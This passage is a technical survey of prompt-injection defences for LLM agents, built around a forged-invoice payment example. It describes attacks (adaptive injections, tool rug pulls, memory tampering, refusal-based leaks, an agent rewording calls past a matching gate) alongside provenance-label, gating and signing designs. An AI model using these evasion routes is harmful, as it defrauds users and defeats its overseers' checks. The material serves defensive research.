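Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks, but a real forger can change the email after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt in this way, knew how the defence worked and had plenty of computing power. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 was robust.

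The 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested included StruQ and spotlighting. In an agent benchmark, fixed attacks on spotlighting succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on it. The version of spotlighting that Nasr and colleagues describe relies on delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against. Random datamarking or encoding might do better, but neither would stop an attacker who gets the model to comply through the content of the email, without tampering with the tag.

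*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap. For each of several defences for the small model Qwen3-4B, it compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

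### Measurements on 2026 models

The newest large models resist injections much better than the models in the original studies. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
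| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which is not in this comparison. In OpenAI's own tests, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. Astra also resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override the system or developer. An automated attacker called GPT-Red produced the attacks, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the results are weaker evidence about attackers who work differently.

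Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 includes tests with adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and browsing. No attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios against browsing agents running in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of browser attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

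Results also depend heavily on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With the safeguards, the chance within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

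All these rates measure a whole trained model, sometimes with other safeguards, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from role tags. Opus 5 also did badly in Edelman and colleagues' test of forged roles, so a low attack success rate on one benchmark doesn't mean a model tracks sources reliably.

### Repeated attempts

A success rate of 1% may sound safe, but an agent that reads email all day gives outsiders many chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

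1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a forger sends the user's agent 100 emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Repeated prompt injection attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

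One likely reason is that some situations are more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack never works on half of an agent's tasks and works 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task, the probability of at least one success is about 43%. Similarly, a model that ignores an email once will probably ignore an identical copy.

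Dependence can also help the attacker. A forger who learns from each failure may write a better email next time, so the probability of success rises with each attempt. If 100 companies use the same agent and the forger finds an email that works on one of them, it may work on most of the others. But a company that notices an early attempt can block the sender. The formula is a useful warning that small rates add up, but it can't predict how often a particular agent will fail.

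### What a tag can do

ASIDE shows that a model's activations can correctly encode whether a token belongs to an instruction or to data while the model still follows injected commands. Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of token apart from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. With ASIDE, the classifier was 100% accurate from the start of processing, but the model still followed 41.3% of the injected commands in StruQ's familiar attacks, compared with 43.3% for the standard version.

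The tag did have some influence. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the embeddings of instructions instead of data, an ASIDE model followed it almost twice as often. But a tag only gives the model information, and the model's response also depends on its training and the rest of the context. In the Harlow case, a correct tag shows that 9902 came from an outside email. A careful model could then compare 9902 with the note listing 4417 and ask the user, but the tag doesn't force the model to.

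*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that tried to extract secrets and adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it prevented leaks, with none in 15,000 attacks. Checking a reply for a known secret is easier than deciding whether a payment is legitimate, however. To block a payment to 9902, code outside the model would need its own record that the number came from an email.

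## Provenance labels kept outside the model

When the email tool returns the Harlow invoice, the harness can store the text with a provenance label that records its source. The label stays outside the model and changes only by fixed rules. Neither the sender nor the model can write to it, so nothing written in an email can alter it. Before a payment goes out, ordinary code looks up the label on the account number and decides whether an account number may come from an outside email.

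The lookup is simple as long as the text is unchanged. But an agent summarizes, translates and combines what it reads, so the harness also needs a rule for labelling the result.

### Combining labels

Dorothy Denning set out such a rule for secrets in ordinary programs in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Each piece of data belongs to a security class, and information may flow only to a class at least as restrictive as its own. The classes form a lattice, so any two have a least upper bound, which is the least restrictive class that covers both. A result computed from two inputs belongs to the least upper bound of their classes. For example, a report that combines salary and medical records needs the protection of both.

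Kenneth Biba's 1977 model applies the same idea to integrity. Untrustworthy data must not flow where trustworthy data is needed, and a result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. In one version of the model, a program's integrity level drops when it reads less trustworthy data, much as an agent becomes less reliable after it opens a stranger's email.

For an agent, a label can simply be a set of sources. Maloyan and Namiot, who traced the health-check attack through OpenClaw, define a source as a combination of channel, person and device, and credit Denning with their rule for combining labels. If L(x) is the set of sources that contributed to x, and f is any operation that makes a new item out of x₁ to xₙ, then

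L(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ).

Suppose the user typed the memory note that lists 4417, and the invoice that lists 9902 came from an outside address. The agent condenses both into one line, "Harlow: 4417 in notes, 9902 on October invoice". The label of this summary is

{user} ∪ {outside sender} = {user, outside sender},

and under Biba's rule the summary is as untrustworthy as the email. The harness attaches the label without consulting the model, so even a summary that never mentions the email keeps the email's sender as a source. This solves the problem of compaction erasing where a claim came from.

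But the label covers the whole summary, so it lists the outside sender as a source of the number 4417, even though the user typed it. Code that reads the label can't determine who supplied each of the two numbers.

### Over-tainting

In an ordinary program, a label can follow a single variable, because the code shows which inputs each calculation uses. In a language model, each output token can depend on any token before it, and nobody can reliably tell from outside the model which ones influenced it. A cautious harness is therefore designed as if all of them did, and gives everything the model writes the label of the entire context.

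Maloyan and Namiot make this assumption in the gate they propose. The harness records every item that has appeared in the context since the session began, and each action the model requests inherits the sources of all of them. An attacker can't remove a passage's label by having the model paraphrase it, because the paraphrase is also model output and inherits the same sources. The gate refuses an action if the harness can't list everything that contributed to it, for example because a skill ran in a sandbox that the harness doesn't monitor.

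This caution causes over-tainting. Suppose the user asks the agent to read the morning's email and then reorder printer paper from the usual shop. The order has nothing to do with the email, but the model wrote it with thirty messages in its context, so the order's label lists thirty outside senders. A rule against outside sources in payments therefore blocks the order. If the user relaxes the rule to let the order through, the agent can also pay the forged Harlow invoice.

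Maloyan and Namiot's answer is to let the owner overrule the label, one action at a time. The owner approves a digest of the action,

δ = H(kind of action, contributing items, arguments, target, device),

and the approval expires, works only once and arrives over a separate channel that the model cannot write to. In the health-check attack, the scheduled job would have a stranger's email among its sources, so the harness would ask the owner before creating it. Changing the web address afterwards would change the digest, and repeating the approved request would fail because the approval is already spent. OpenClaw has approvals for shell commands, but they depend on which tool the agent wants to use and ignore where the contents of the request came from.

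The proposed gate covers every action whose effect leaves the agent, outlasts the session or changes something that another person will later read. That includes most of the useful work of an agent that handles email, and an owner who has to approve dozens of actions a day will probably stop reading the requests. Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate is sound under seven assumptions about how the owner deploys it. They did not measure how well it stops attacks, leaving that to later work, and their example code covers five of the ten points where the harness would have to intervene.

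### CaMeL fixes the steps before reading

CaMeL, a design from 2025, avoids over-tainting by choosing the agent's steps before any outside text arrives. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. For the Harlow payment, the program might be:

```
invoice = search_email("Harlow Supplies October invoice")
amount  = extract(invoice, "amount due")
account = extract(invoice, "account number")
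pay("Harlow Supplies", account, amount)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. A second model extracts the amount and the account number, but it has no tools and can only fill in the requested values. The sentence in the email about updating Harlow's contact details has no effect, because no line of the program updates contact details and the email can't add one after the program is written.

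The software labels the account number, `account`, with the email as its source and carries that label through the program. Before running the last line, it checks the payment tool's policy. If the policy allows payees' account numbers only from the user or the company's supplier records, the software stops the payment to account 9902. If nobody has written such a policy, the program runs as planned and pays the forger.

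Qu and colleagues point to two limitations of this approach. A planner that cannot see outside content works poorly on tasks whose steps depend on that content. For example, a request to "do what Priya asks in her email" contains almost nothing to plan from. Someone also has to write the policies for each tool by hand, which becomes impractical when an agent can use a large marketplace of third-party tools.

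### FIDES hides values from the planner

FIDES, also from 2025, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after the previous one finishes. The planner, the part of the harness that manages the model's calls, attaches a secrecy label and an integrity label to every message and tool result. The planner checks these labels against a policy each time the model proposes a tool call.

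The planner can limit over-tainting by hiding untrusted results from the model. When the email search returns the invoice, the planner stores it in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the context. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the invoice. The context stays trusted, so a later order for printer paper goes through. If the model passes the name to the payment tool, the account number the tool receives still carries the email's label, and a policy like the one above would reject it.

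Hiding a value works well when the agent only has to move it from one place to another. But when the model has to read the invoice to decide what to do next, the context takes on the email's label, and so does every later step. FIDES and CaMeL both face this trade-off. Qu and colleagues observe that relaxing the separation to make the agent more useful brings back the risk that it mistakes outside text for an instruction.

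### CXI checks each field before execution

Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), which Santos-Grueiro published in July 2026, lets an agent read untrusted text freely and puts the check at the last moment before a tool runs. CXI calls any text that an attacker could write or influence writable context (W). A protected field (X) is any part of a tool call that selects, authorizes or changes an outside effect, such as the tool's name, the recipient or the account number. A typed release (D) carries one validated value from writable text to one field. The central rule is

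W ↛ X unless W → D(authorized) → X.

Writable text may reach a protected field only through an authorized typed release made for that field. The same rule applies to decisions to make or repeat the call.

Suppose the model has read the forged invoice and proposes to pay 1,200 pounds to Harlow Supplies at 9902, with the reference "October invoice". The payment would go through CXI's gate in six steps:

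1. The harness turns the proposal into an action manifest, a record in a standard form of the tool, the fields, the user, the policy version and the state of the system. Any later change to the action changes the manifest's digest.
2. The gate checks the fields. The user's request is the authority for the payee's name. The amount came from the invoice, but the policy has a typed release for it, which accepts a positive sum below a set limit and permits it only in this payment's amount field. For the account number, the policy accepts only the company's supplier record. The number 9902 has no release and no trusted source, so the gate rejects the payment. The remaining steps assume that the agent tries again with 4417 from the supplier record.
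3. The gate checks the effect. Trusted code works out what the bank would do with the request and compares this with the effect that the policy authorized.
4. The gate checks the call itself. The user asked for one payment, so the trusted state holds one permission to pay, limited to this task and with an expiry time.
5. A ledger marks the permission as used and issues a lease, a token that allows one execution.
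6. The payment tool runs with that lease. An identical second call fails because the permission is gone.

The payment reference needs no authority if the bank treats it as plain text. CXI calls such a field an opaque slot. If another agent later reads the reference and can act on it, it counts as writable context again.

The effect check matters more for code than for payments. A software patch normally depends on what an outsider wrote in a bug report, so a rule against outside influence would make the agent useless. CXI instead authorizes the exact change to the repository, including the file paths, the old and new contents, and the version the patch applies to. Applying the same patch to a different version requires a new authorization.

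### Separating a value from the choice of it

CXI counts a field as derived from writable text if that text determined which value was chosen, even when the value itself comes from a trusted record. For example, the company's supplier record might list two accounts for Harlow, one of which is closed, and the email might ask for payment to the older one. The account number would then come from the trusted record, but a stranger would have chosen it.

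A single model call that reads the email and fills in every field would therefore taint all of them. CXI avoids this by generating the protected fields separately. With a hosted model, which the developer can reach only over the internet, a reader model sees the email and returns typed facts. Other calls then write the protected fields, and each sees only trusted material and the releases meant for its field.

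With an open-weight model, the developer can also control the computation. The strictest method generates each protected field from a fresh prompt that leaves out the email. A faster method keeps the email in the prompt but stops the model from attending to the email's tokens while it generates the protected field. Text the model generated earlier may already reflect the email, so a stronger setting blocks attention to that text too. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that even the stronger setting removes all of the email's influence inside the model.

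The three designs place the burden differently:

| Design | What the deciding model reads | Where software checks the labels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The user's request only | At each tool call in a fixed program | Tasks whose steps depend on outside text |
| FIDES | Trusted text and the names of hidden values | At each call the model proposes | Decisions that require a hidden value |
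| CXI | Everything, except when writing protected fields | At a gate just before execution | A detailed policy for every field |

### What CXI's tests found

Santos-Grueiro both designed and tested CXI. In the main test, coding agents received 400 tasks in software repositories. There were no escapes, meaning that no unauthorized field, effect or call reached execution.

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
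| Task completed safely | 231 |
| Unreadable output from the model | 73 |
| Readable proposal with no authorization for its effect | 61 |
| Authorized action ran but did not complete the task | 35 |

The absence of escapes should be read alongside the agents' 58% task completion rate, because a gate that blocked everything would also have no escapes. That rate doesn't show how many of the failures CXI caused, because models fail some coding tasks without any gate. For example, the 73 unreadable outputs failed before the gate had an action to check.

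The CXI evaluation also included 720 episodes on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The agents safely completed 199 of them (28%), but this figure combines six defence conditions, so it is not a success rate for CXI alone. In the conditions with the full effect check, the gate admitted 204 actions, again with no observed escape.

There were no escapes, even though the models often proposed unauthorized values for protected fields. In one adversarial test, open-weight models did so in 196 of 300 cases, and adding the field policy to the prompt reduced this to 67. Hosted models did so in 85 of 400 cases without the policy in the prompt and in none with it. Explaining the rules to a model clearly helps, but the 67 remaining cases are a good reason to enforce them outside the model.

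A smaller test compared CXI with partial versions of the same idea on 20 constructed attacks. A version that tracked only the source of each argument rejected 12, and a version that set permissions for each field but kept no ledger of calls rejected 10. CXI rejected all 20 and allowed all six legitimate cases. The partial versions are approximations, so the scores can't be used to rank CXI against CaMeL or FIDES.

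These results all depend on the policy. If the policy had allowed any eight-digit number from an invoice to fill the account field, the gate would have approved 9902 and recorded no escape. Such mistakes are easy to make. An audit of CXI's own policies, which covered 24 tools and other endpoints with 149 fields, initially found 18 problems, including approvals in free text and releases with no fixed destination. Speed is another drawback with hosted models, where a full request in the AgentDojo tests took between 9 and 15 seconds.

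### Influence through a refused call

The labels in CaMeL and FIDES follow data that a tool has returned. A refused call returns no data, but the agent still learns something from the refusal. In an example from *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), the agent receives an injected instruction to read a protected password file, and the harness refuses the call. The agent infers that the file exists, since the error would otherwise have been "file not found", and emails this fact to the attacker. The email carries no label because it contains no protected text. Denning had described the equivalent in ordinary programs, where the branch a program takes can reveal a value that is never copied.

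Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor keeps a graph of tool calls, their results and the individual fields in those results. It also records each refused call and draws an edge from it to the next call the agent makes. If a path from a refusal leads to a proposed call, the monitor blocks that call. Each call in the graph takes the lowest trust level among everything that led to it, so the monitor also catches an untrusted email that passes through a harmless formatting tool before it reaches a payment.

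In Chinaei's own test, which did not use a language model, the monitor blocked all three attacks, while a simpler version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. Chinaei wrote the scenarios to match the three features that the simpler version lacked, so the result shows that those features work, but not how often the monitor would block real attacks.

Linking a refusal to the next call is a rough guess about what influenced the agent. Suppose the harness refuses to open a payroll file, and the agent then sends the user's colleague an unrelated meeting time. The monitor blocks the message even though it is harmless. If the link also counts refusals that the monitor itself has just issued, one refusal could block every later call, and a practical system would need a way to stop this. The monitor may also miss an agent that leaks the information several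 steps later. Chinaei acknowledges both kinds of error, but argues for the rule because it is fast, predictable and suited to attacks that probe and then quickly leak.

### When the agent rewrites the text

Another way to avoid over-tainting is to label a value only if its text matches something the agent has read. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that does this. The gate stores fingerprints of short stretches of every registered document, 12 characters long in the paper's implementation, and compares them with the fields of each outgoing tool call. An order for printer paper is then not tainted by thirty emails in the context, because it repeats none of their text.

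A gate that blocks requests matching registered text fails when the agent rewords them. In one test, the agent could permanently delete emails only if the user had given standing permission, and a planted memory file falsely claimed that the user had. The gate blocked a request that matched registered text, but the agent reworded the parameters and a later request reached the simulated deletion tool. An agent can do this without trying to evade the gate, since models often rephrase a request after an error. Translation and inference would have the same effect, because the new text may share no phrases with the original.

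Matching also blocks legitimate work. Agents often copy text from one file to another, and a matching rule cannot always distinguish this from theft. When Zhang and colleagues ran 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, the gate denied at least one request in six of them. They attribute five of the eight denials to ordinary reuse of content and two to similar file names. The remaining denial correctly applied the configured rule. They did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

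Part of this problem arose because the gate scanned the agent's explanations of its commands as well as the commands. Simply restricting the scan to fields that transmit data removed four false denials. The harness can also limit enforcement. In these tests, the version for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, could record a suspicious call but not stop it.

AGATE and the gate by Maloyan and Namiot make opposite errors. Labelling by context marks the printer paper as suspect because a stranger's email was in the same context, while labelling by text match marks a reworded theft as clean. CXI's separate field writers avoid both errors for the fields they cover, but only because the policy names those fields in advance.

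### Labels lost between components

Between the model and the bank, a payment often passes through several programs, perhaps written by different companies. One checks the policy, another converts the request into the bank's format, and a third sends it. The label can be lost between them even if each program works correctly by its own standards.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment whose destination is an alias for a merchant. The policy program approves the alias, and the next program replaces it with an account number. If that second program is faulty or compromised, it can put in the attacker's account number and sign the result with a valid signature. A list of allowed tools would not block the call, because it still uses the payment tool, and a permit issued at this point would cover exactly the attacker's account. In the Harlow case, the user could approve a payment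 to "Harlow Supplies" and the money could still go to 9902.

The CONTINUITY system requires evidence for every change along the way. A program that turns an alias into an account number must attach a statement from a trusted directory that links the two. The check still passes if the directory wrongly lists 9902 for Harlow, so the directory has to be right. The chain must also start from a grant that a trusted issuer signed, and the final program checks that nobody has revoked or already used the permission.

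Typed releases here restrict more than a value's type. Each release specifies the source, the exact value, the field it may fill, the task and an expiry time, and sets bounds on the value. In the finance example, an amount taken from outside data must be between 1 and 20,000 cents. A release with the same bounds in pence would not cover Harlow's invoice of 1,200 pounds, which would need a higher limit or another source of authority.

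Zheng and Yang, the founders of ZAST.AI, tested the system on 2,560 simulated attacks built from 32 kinds of fault. None caused a harmful effect, and all 700 harmless tasks went through. The best incomplete system they tried, which combined a policy check with a final check, let 65.6% of the attacks through. They rightly present these figures as a conformance test, since no language model took part and they both chose the faults and built the system to stop them. The comparison with the incomplete system is still useful because it shows how much can go wrong between two checks that are each sound.

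### Honest mistakes

Provenance can also help with errors that involve no attacker. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, study cases such as an agent that tries to send a friend 30 dollars when the user asked it to request 30 dollars from the friend. For each proposed call, their system, ProvenanceGuard, checks in three stages whether the tool fits the task, whether evidence in the context supports each argument, and whether the user's request has only one reasonable reading.

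A language model makes these judgements, so ProvenanceGuard does not use fixed provenance labels. In tests by She and colleagues with 11 models, its error rate on misaligned actions was 2.1% on one benchmark and 18.7% on another. Simply asking a model to judge the action gave error rates of 44.3% and 32.4%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful tasks on the second benchmark, 13.0% compared with 31.2%.

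ProvenanceGuard would be a weak defence against the forged invoice, because it checks whether evidence for a value exists and not, as CXI does, whether that evidence has authority over the field. Here the forgery itself is the evidence for the number 9902. ProvenanceGuard might still stop the payment if it treated the two account numbers as two possible readings of the request and asked the user which one was meant.

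### Comparing the defences

Qu and colleagues compared 11 defences against their four properties, which cover the agent's tools, instruction sources, data flow and judgement. They rated each design by analysing how it works, without running attacks against it. A rating of "full" means the design provably enforces the property, and "partial" means it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker may be able to bypass.

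| Defence | Instructions | Data flow | Judgement | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield, DRIFT | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Partial | Guaranteed where a policy applies | None | None |
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
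| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The first four rows list defences for agents in general, which assume that tools behave as described. PromptArmor and PIA-Detection filter for injected commands, and TaskShield uses a model to check whether each call serves the user's task. DRIFT plans the calls in advance and uses a model to check departures from the plan, while Progent enforces written limits on each tool. The other rows list defences for OpenClaw, where users install tools from strangers. These mostly confine a tool or scan it for known bad patterns, which limits the damage but can't prove that the tool has no hidden behaviour.

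CaMeL has the only full marks in the table. Its full marks for data flow mean that the software will reliably enforce a policy, but someone still has to write the right policy. CaMeL also trusts its tools, so a malicious payment tool could accept 4417 and send the money elsewhere. Combining CaMeL with a sandbox would cover more of the table, but the judgement column would still have no mark above "partial".

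### Why biased judgement remains open

PromptArmor, PIA-Detection and IronClaw have partial marks for judgement because they filter or clean up the text the model reads, and SecureClaw has one because of its behavioural rules. Filters can remove a sentence that orders a reviewing agent to give a paper the top score. They are much less useful against a sentence that only praises the paper, because many legitimate papers contain similar praise.

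Labels can't distinguish fair review scores from unfair ones, because the agent is supposed to be influenced by the paper, which is untrusted text. The union rule correctly lists the paper's author as a source of the review score, but every score the agent could give would have the same label. Blocking scores with that label would block every review, and hiding the paper from the model, as FIDES can, would leave it nothing to review.

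A typed release can admit the score as a whole number from 1 to 10. This is useful because it prevents the paper's text from triggering an email or a file change through the score field, but it doesn't show when a 9 should have been a 5. Qu and colleagues similarly point out that a biased review can pass through CaMeL without any unauthorized tool call.

The same applies when the user asks the agent to choose among three stationery suppliers and one supplier's website gives a slanted account of the other two. CXI could restrict the supplier field to firms the company has already approved. This would stop an unapproved firm from winning the order with a slanted website, but an approved supplier could still do so.

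## Hashes, signatures and hash chains

An agent can rely on its provenance labels, policies, history, memory notes and tool descriptors only if nobody changes them in storage. Digests and signatures can expose such changes, but the harness needs rules for exactly what to record, where to keep the record and who may sign it.

### Pinning a tool descriptor

The simplest check is pinning. Before a tool descriptor enters the context, the harness compares its digest with that of the version the user approved. If the two differ, the harness leaves the tool out until the user approves the new version.

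The digest must cover every field the model reads, including argument descriptions, or an attacker can put the new instruction in a field the digest leaves out. The harness should also tie the pinned digest to the server's address. Otherwise a different server could offer an identical descriptor and receive the user's data.

In *ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), pinning stopped a rug pull in all ten trials. However, if the pin is stored with the agent's other state, anyone who restores an older copy of that state also restores the older pin. Pinning also can't detect a description that was already poisoned when the user approved it, because every later comparison uses that poisoned version as the reference.

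### Canonical encoding

A hash function works on bytes, and the same content can be encoded in several ways. A server might send a tool's fields in a different order, or write 1200 as 1200.0. The meaning is unchanged, but the digest differs and the user gets a false alarm. The harness can prevent this by converting the content to a canonical encoding before hashing it. This encoding fixes the field order, spacing and number format.

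A more dangerous problem is that two different records can produce the same bytes. Suppose a program joins an amount and an account number without marking the boundary between them. A payment of 1200 to account 4417 and a payment of 120 to account 04417 both become 12004417, so a signature on one is also valid for the other. *MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026), a protocol for checking records of an agent's memory, avoids this by writing the length of each variable field before the field. It also begins each input with a label for its purpose, so that nobody can pass off the digest of one kind of record as that of another.

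Saidi wrote two checkers in different programming languages, and they gave the same verdict and reason on all 72 test cases. This suggests that the encoding rules are precise, but an outside programmer might still interpret them differently.

Canonical encoding must not remove anything that the model will receive. If the harness strips invisible characters before computing the digest but sends the original text to the model, an attacker can hide an instruction in those characters without changing the digest.

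### Authenticated prompts

*Protecting Context and Prompts*, by Mohan Rajagopalan and Vinay Rao, applies signatures to the agent's instructions. An agent working on the Harlow payment generates narrower instructions for itself, such as "search the email for Harlow's October invoice". In this design, each instruction is a signed prompt with five main fields:

P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

The parent field identifies the instruction from which this one was derived, and the policy lists what it permits. The signature is

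σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K),

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data and K is the agent's private key. As printed, the formula joins the fields without their lengths, so an implementation has to add them.

Each derived prompt also carries the text and signature of its parent and of the root prompt, which is the user's original request. The agent signs the root prompt too, so the signature shows that the agent's software recorded the request, but linking the request to the user depends on a login.

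A policy consists of allowed resources A, denied resources D and constraints C. A derived prompt inherits its policy by these rules:

A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organization)

D(child) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organization)

C(child) = the strictest of the three sets of constraints

Suppose the root policy allows email searches and payments, denies changes to contact details and limits payments to 1,500 pounds, while the payment tool's limit is 5,000. The instruction to pay Harlow inherits the ban on contact changes and the 1,500-pound limit. If the forged email causes the model to request a change to Harlow's contact details, the software blocks it. But the software allows a payment of 1,200 pounds to account 9902, because no rule mentions the account.

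Permissions can only shrink along the chain, because intersecting the allowed resources never adds one and taking the union of the denied resources never removes one. This holds only if the checker computes the inherited policy itself. In the paper's listing of the check, the software verifies the caller's signature but then takes the inherited policy from the caller's request. A compromised agent could sign a request with a looser policy, and only the tool's and the organization's rules would then limit it. The paper also describes verifying the parent's signature, which an implementation would need to do as well.

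In a companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), a missing policy adds no restrictions. If a company forgets to write a rule for a new tool, it therefore gets no warning, and only the other policies limit the tool.

### A hash chain for the Harlow payment

*Protecting Context and Prompts* protects the history of a session with a hash chain. The first digest, H₀, covers the initial state. After each tool call, the harness computes

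Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result),

where σ is now the agent's signature on the request for that call. This signature also covers the session's sequence number, so a copy of an old payment request fails once the number has increased.

Suppose Harlow's invoice is genuine and the agent makes three calls before it pays:

| Step | Request | Result | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the email | r₁: 1,200 pounds, account 4417 | H₁ = SHA256(H₀ ‖ σ₁ ‖ r₁) |
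| 2 | Look up Harlow in memory | r₂: "4417. Phone Harlow before using any other account." | H₂ = SHA256(H₁ ‖ σ₂ ‖ r₂) |
| 3 | Check past payments | r₃: October invoice unpaid | H₃ = SHA256(H₂ ‖ σ₃ ‖ r₃) |

An intruder then changes the saved session but leaves the remaining digests as they were. The checker starts from H₀ and recomputes each digest in turn:

| Change | First digest that fails | Stored digest it should equal |
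|---|---|---|
| Edit: r₁ now lists 9902 (r₁′) | SHA256(H₀ ‖ σ₁ ‖ r₁′) | H₁ |
| Insertion: a forged result x after step 1 | SHA256(H₁ ‖ σₓ ‖ x) | H₂ |
| Deletion: step 2 and its digest removed | SHA256(H₁ ‖ σ₃ ‖ r₃) | H₃ |

Each digest depends on the one before it, so a change at step 1 alters its own digest and every later one. But if the intruder deletes the end of the chain, such as step 3 together with H₃, the remaining steps still form a valid chain.

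### Recomputing the whole chain

Since computing a digest requires no secret key, an intruder who can write to the session file can change 4417 to 9902 in r₁, recompute H₁, H₂ and H₃, and overwrite the old values. The checker then finds no errors in the chain. The signature σ₁ doesn't expose the change because it covers only the agent's request to search the email, which hasn't changed.

One remedy is to sign the results as well. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, the tool signs what it returns, and the harness stores a record of each step with both signatures and the digests before and after it. An intruder without the tool's key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered invoice or for an inserted step. To expose the deletion of step 2, a signature must also cover the two digests or the step's number. Otherwise the intruder can remove the step and join the remaining ones, whose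 signatures are all genuine.

Signatures cannot reveal that the last step is missing, because the remaining steps are all genuine. To detect this, the checker needs a copy of H₃, or at least the number of steps, stored where the intruder cannot write. A copy of H₃ also exposes all the other changes, even without signatures, because each of them produces a different final digest.

### Signed changes to memory

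An intruder may be able to mislead an agent without editing any text. Some memory systems give each note a weight that affects how likely a search is to return it. An intruder could lower the weight of the note that lists 4417 and raise the weight of a planted note with 9902, so that the model reads the planted note instead. Both notes would still match their digests.

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) protects these weights with a chain of signed changes. For the i-th change to a note's weight, the software computes

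hᵢ = SHA256(label ‖ note's identifier ‖ old weight ‖ new weight ‖ μᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁),

where μᵢ is the digest of a signed record of the change. A system key, which Saidi calls the housekeeper, also signs the company, note, old weight, new weight and μᵢ together. An intruder can recompute every hᵢ after altering a weight, but cannot make the new housekeeper signature. The software stores weights as whole thousandths because programming languages can differ in how they write decimals.

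Changing a weight directly, without adding to the chain, also fails because the current weight must equal the last one in the chain. When Saidi tested his own system, the database refused all seven kinds of unauthorized change he attempted, and the checker found all four kinds of direct tampering. A complete signed change took a median of 4.9 milliseconds on one machine, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

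### Signed notes and their ancestors

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs the notes themselves. Each entry contains its text, its writer, a trust level, digests of its source and of the context when it was written, and a list of the earlier entries that influenced it (its parents). The writer signs all of this with their own key. A digest of the entry goes into a Merkle log, an append-only record that combines digests in pairs until only one remains. With a few of these digests, a checker can confirm that an entry is in the log without reading the rest.

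When the agent condenses the forged Harlow email into a note, the note gets the agent's valid signature. A checker that looks only at signatures cannot distinguish it from a note based on the user's own words. The list of parents makes the difference. If c is the new entry and p is a parent, MemLineage sets

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }.

Higher numbers mean less trust, w is an estimate from 0 to 1 of how much the parent influenced the entry, and τ is a threshold. The email has the worst level, 3, so the note gets level 3 too, and the software refuses to make a payment based on the note.

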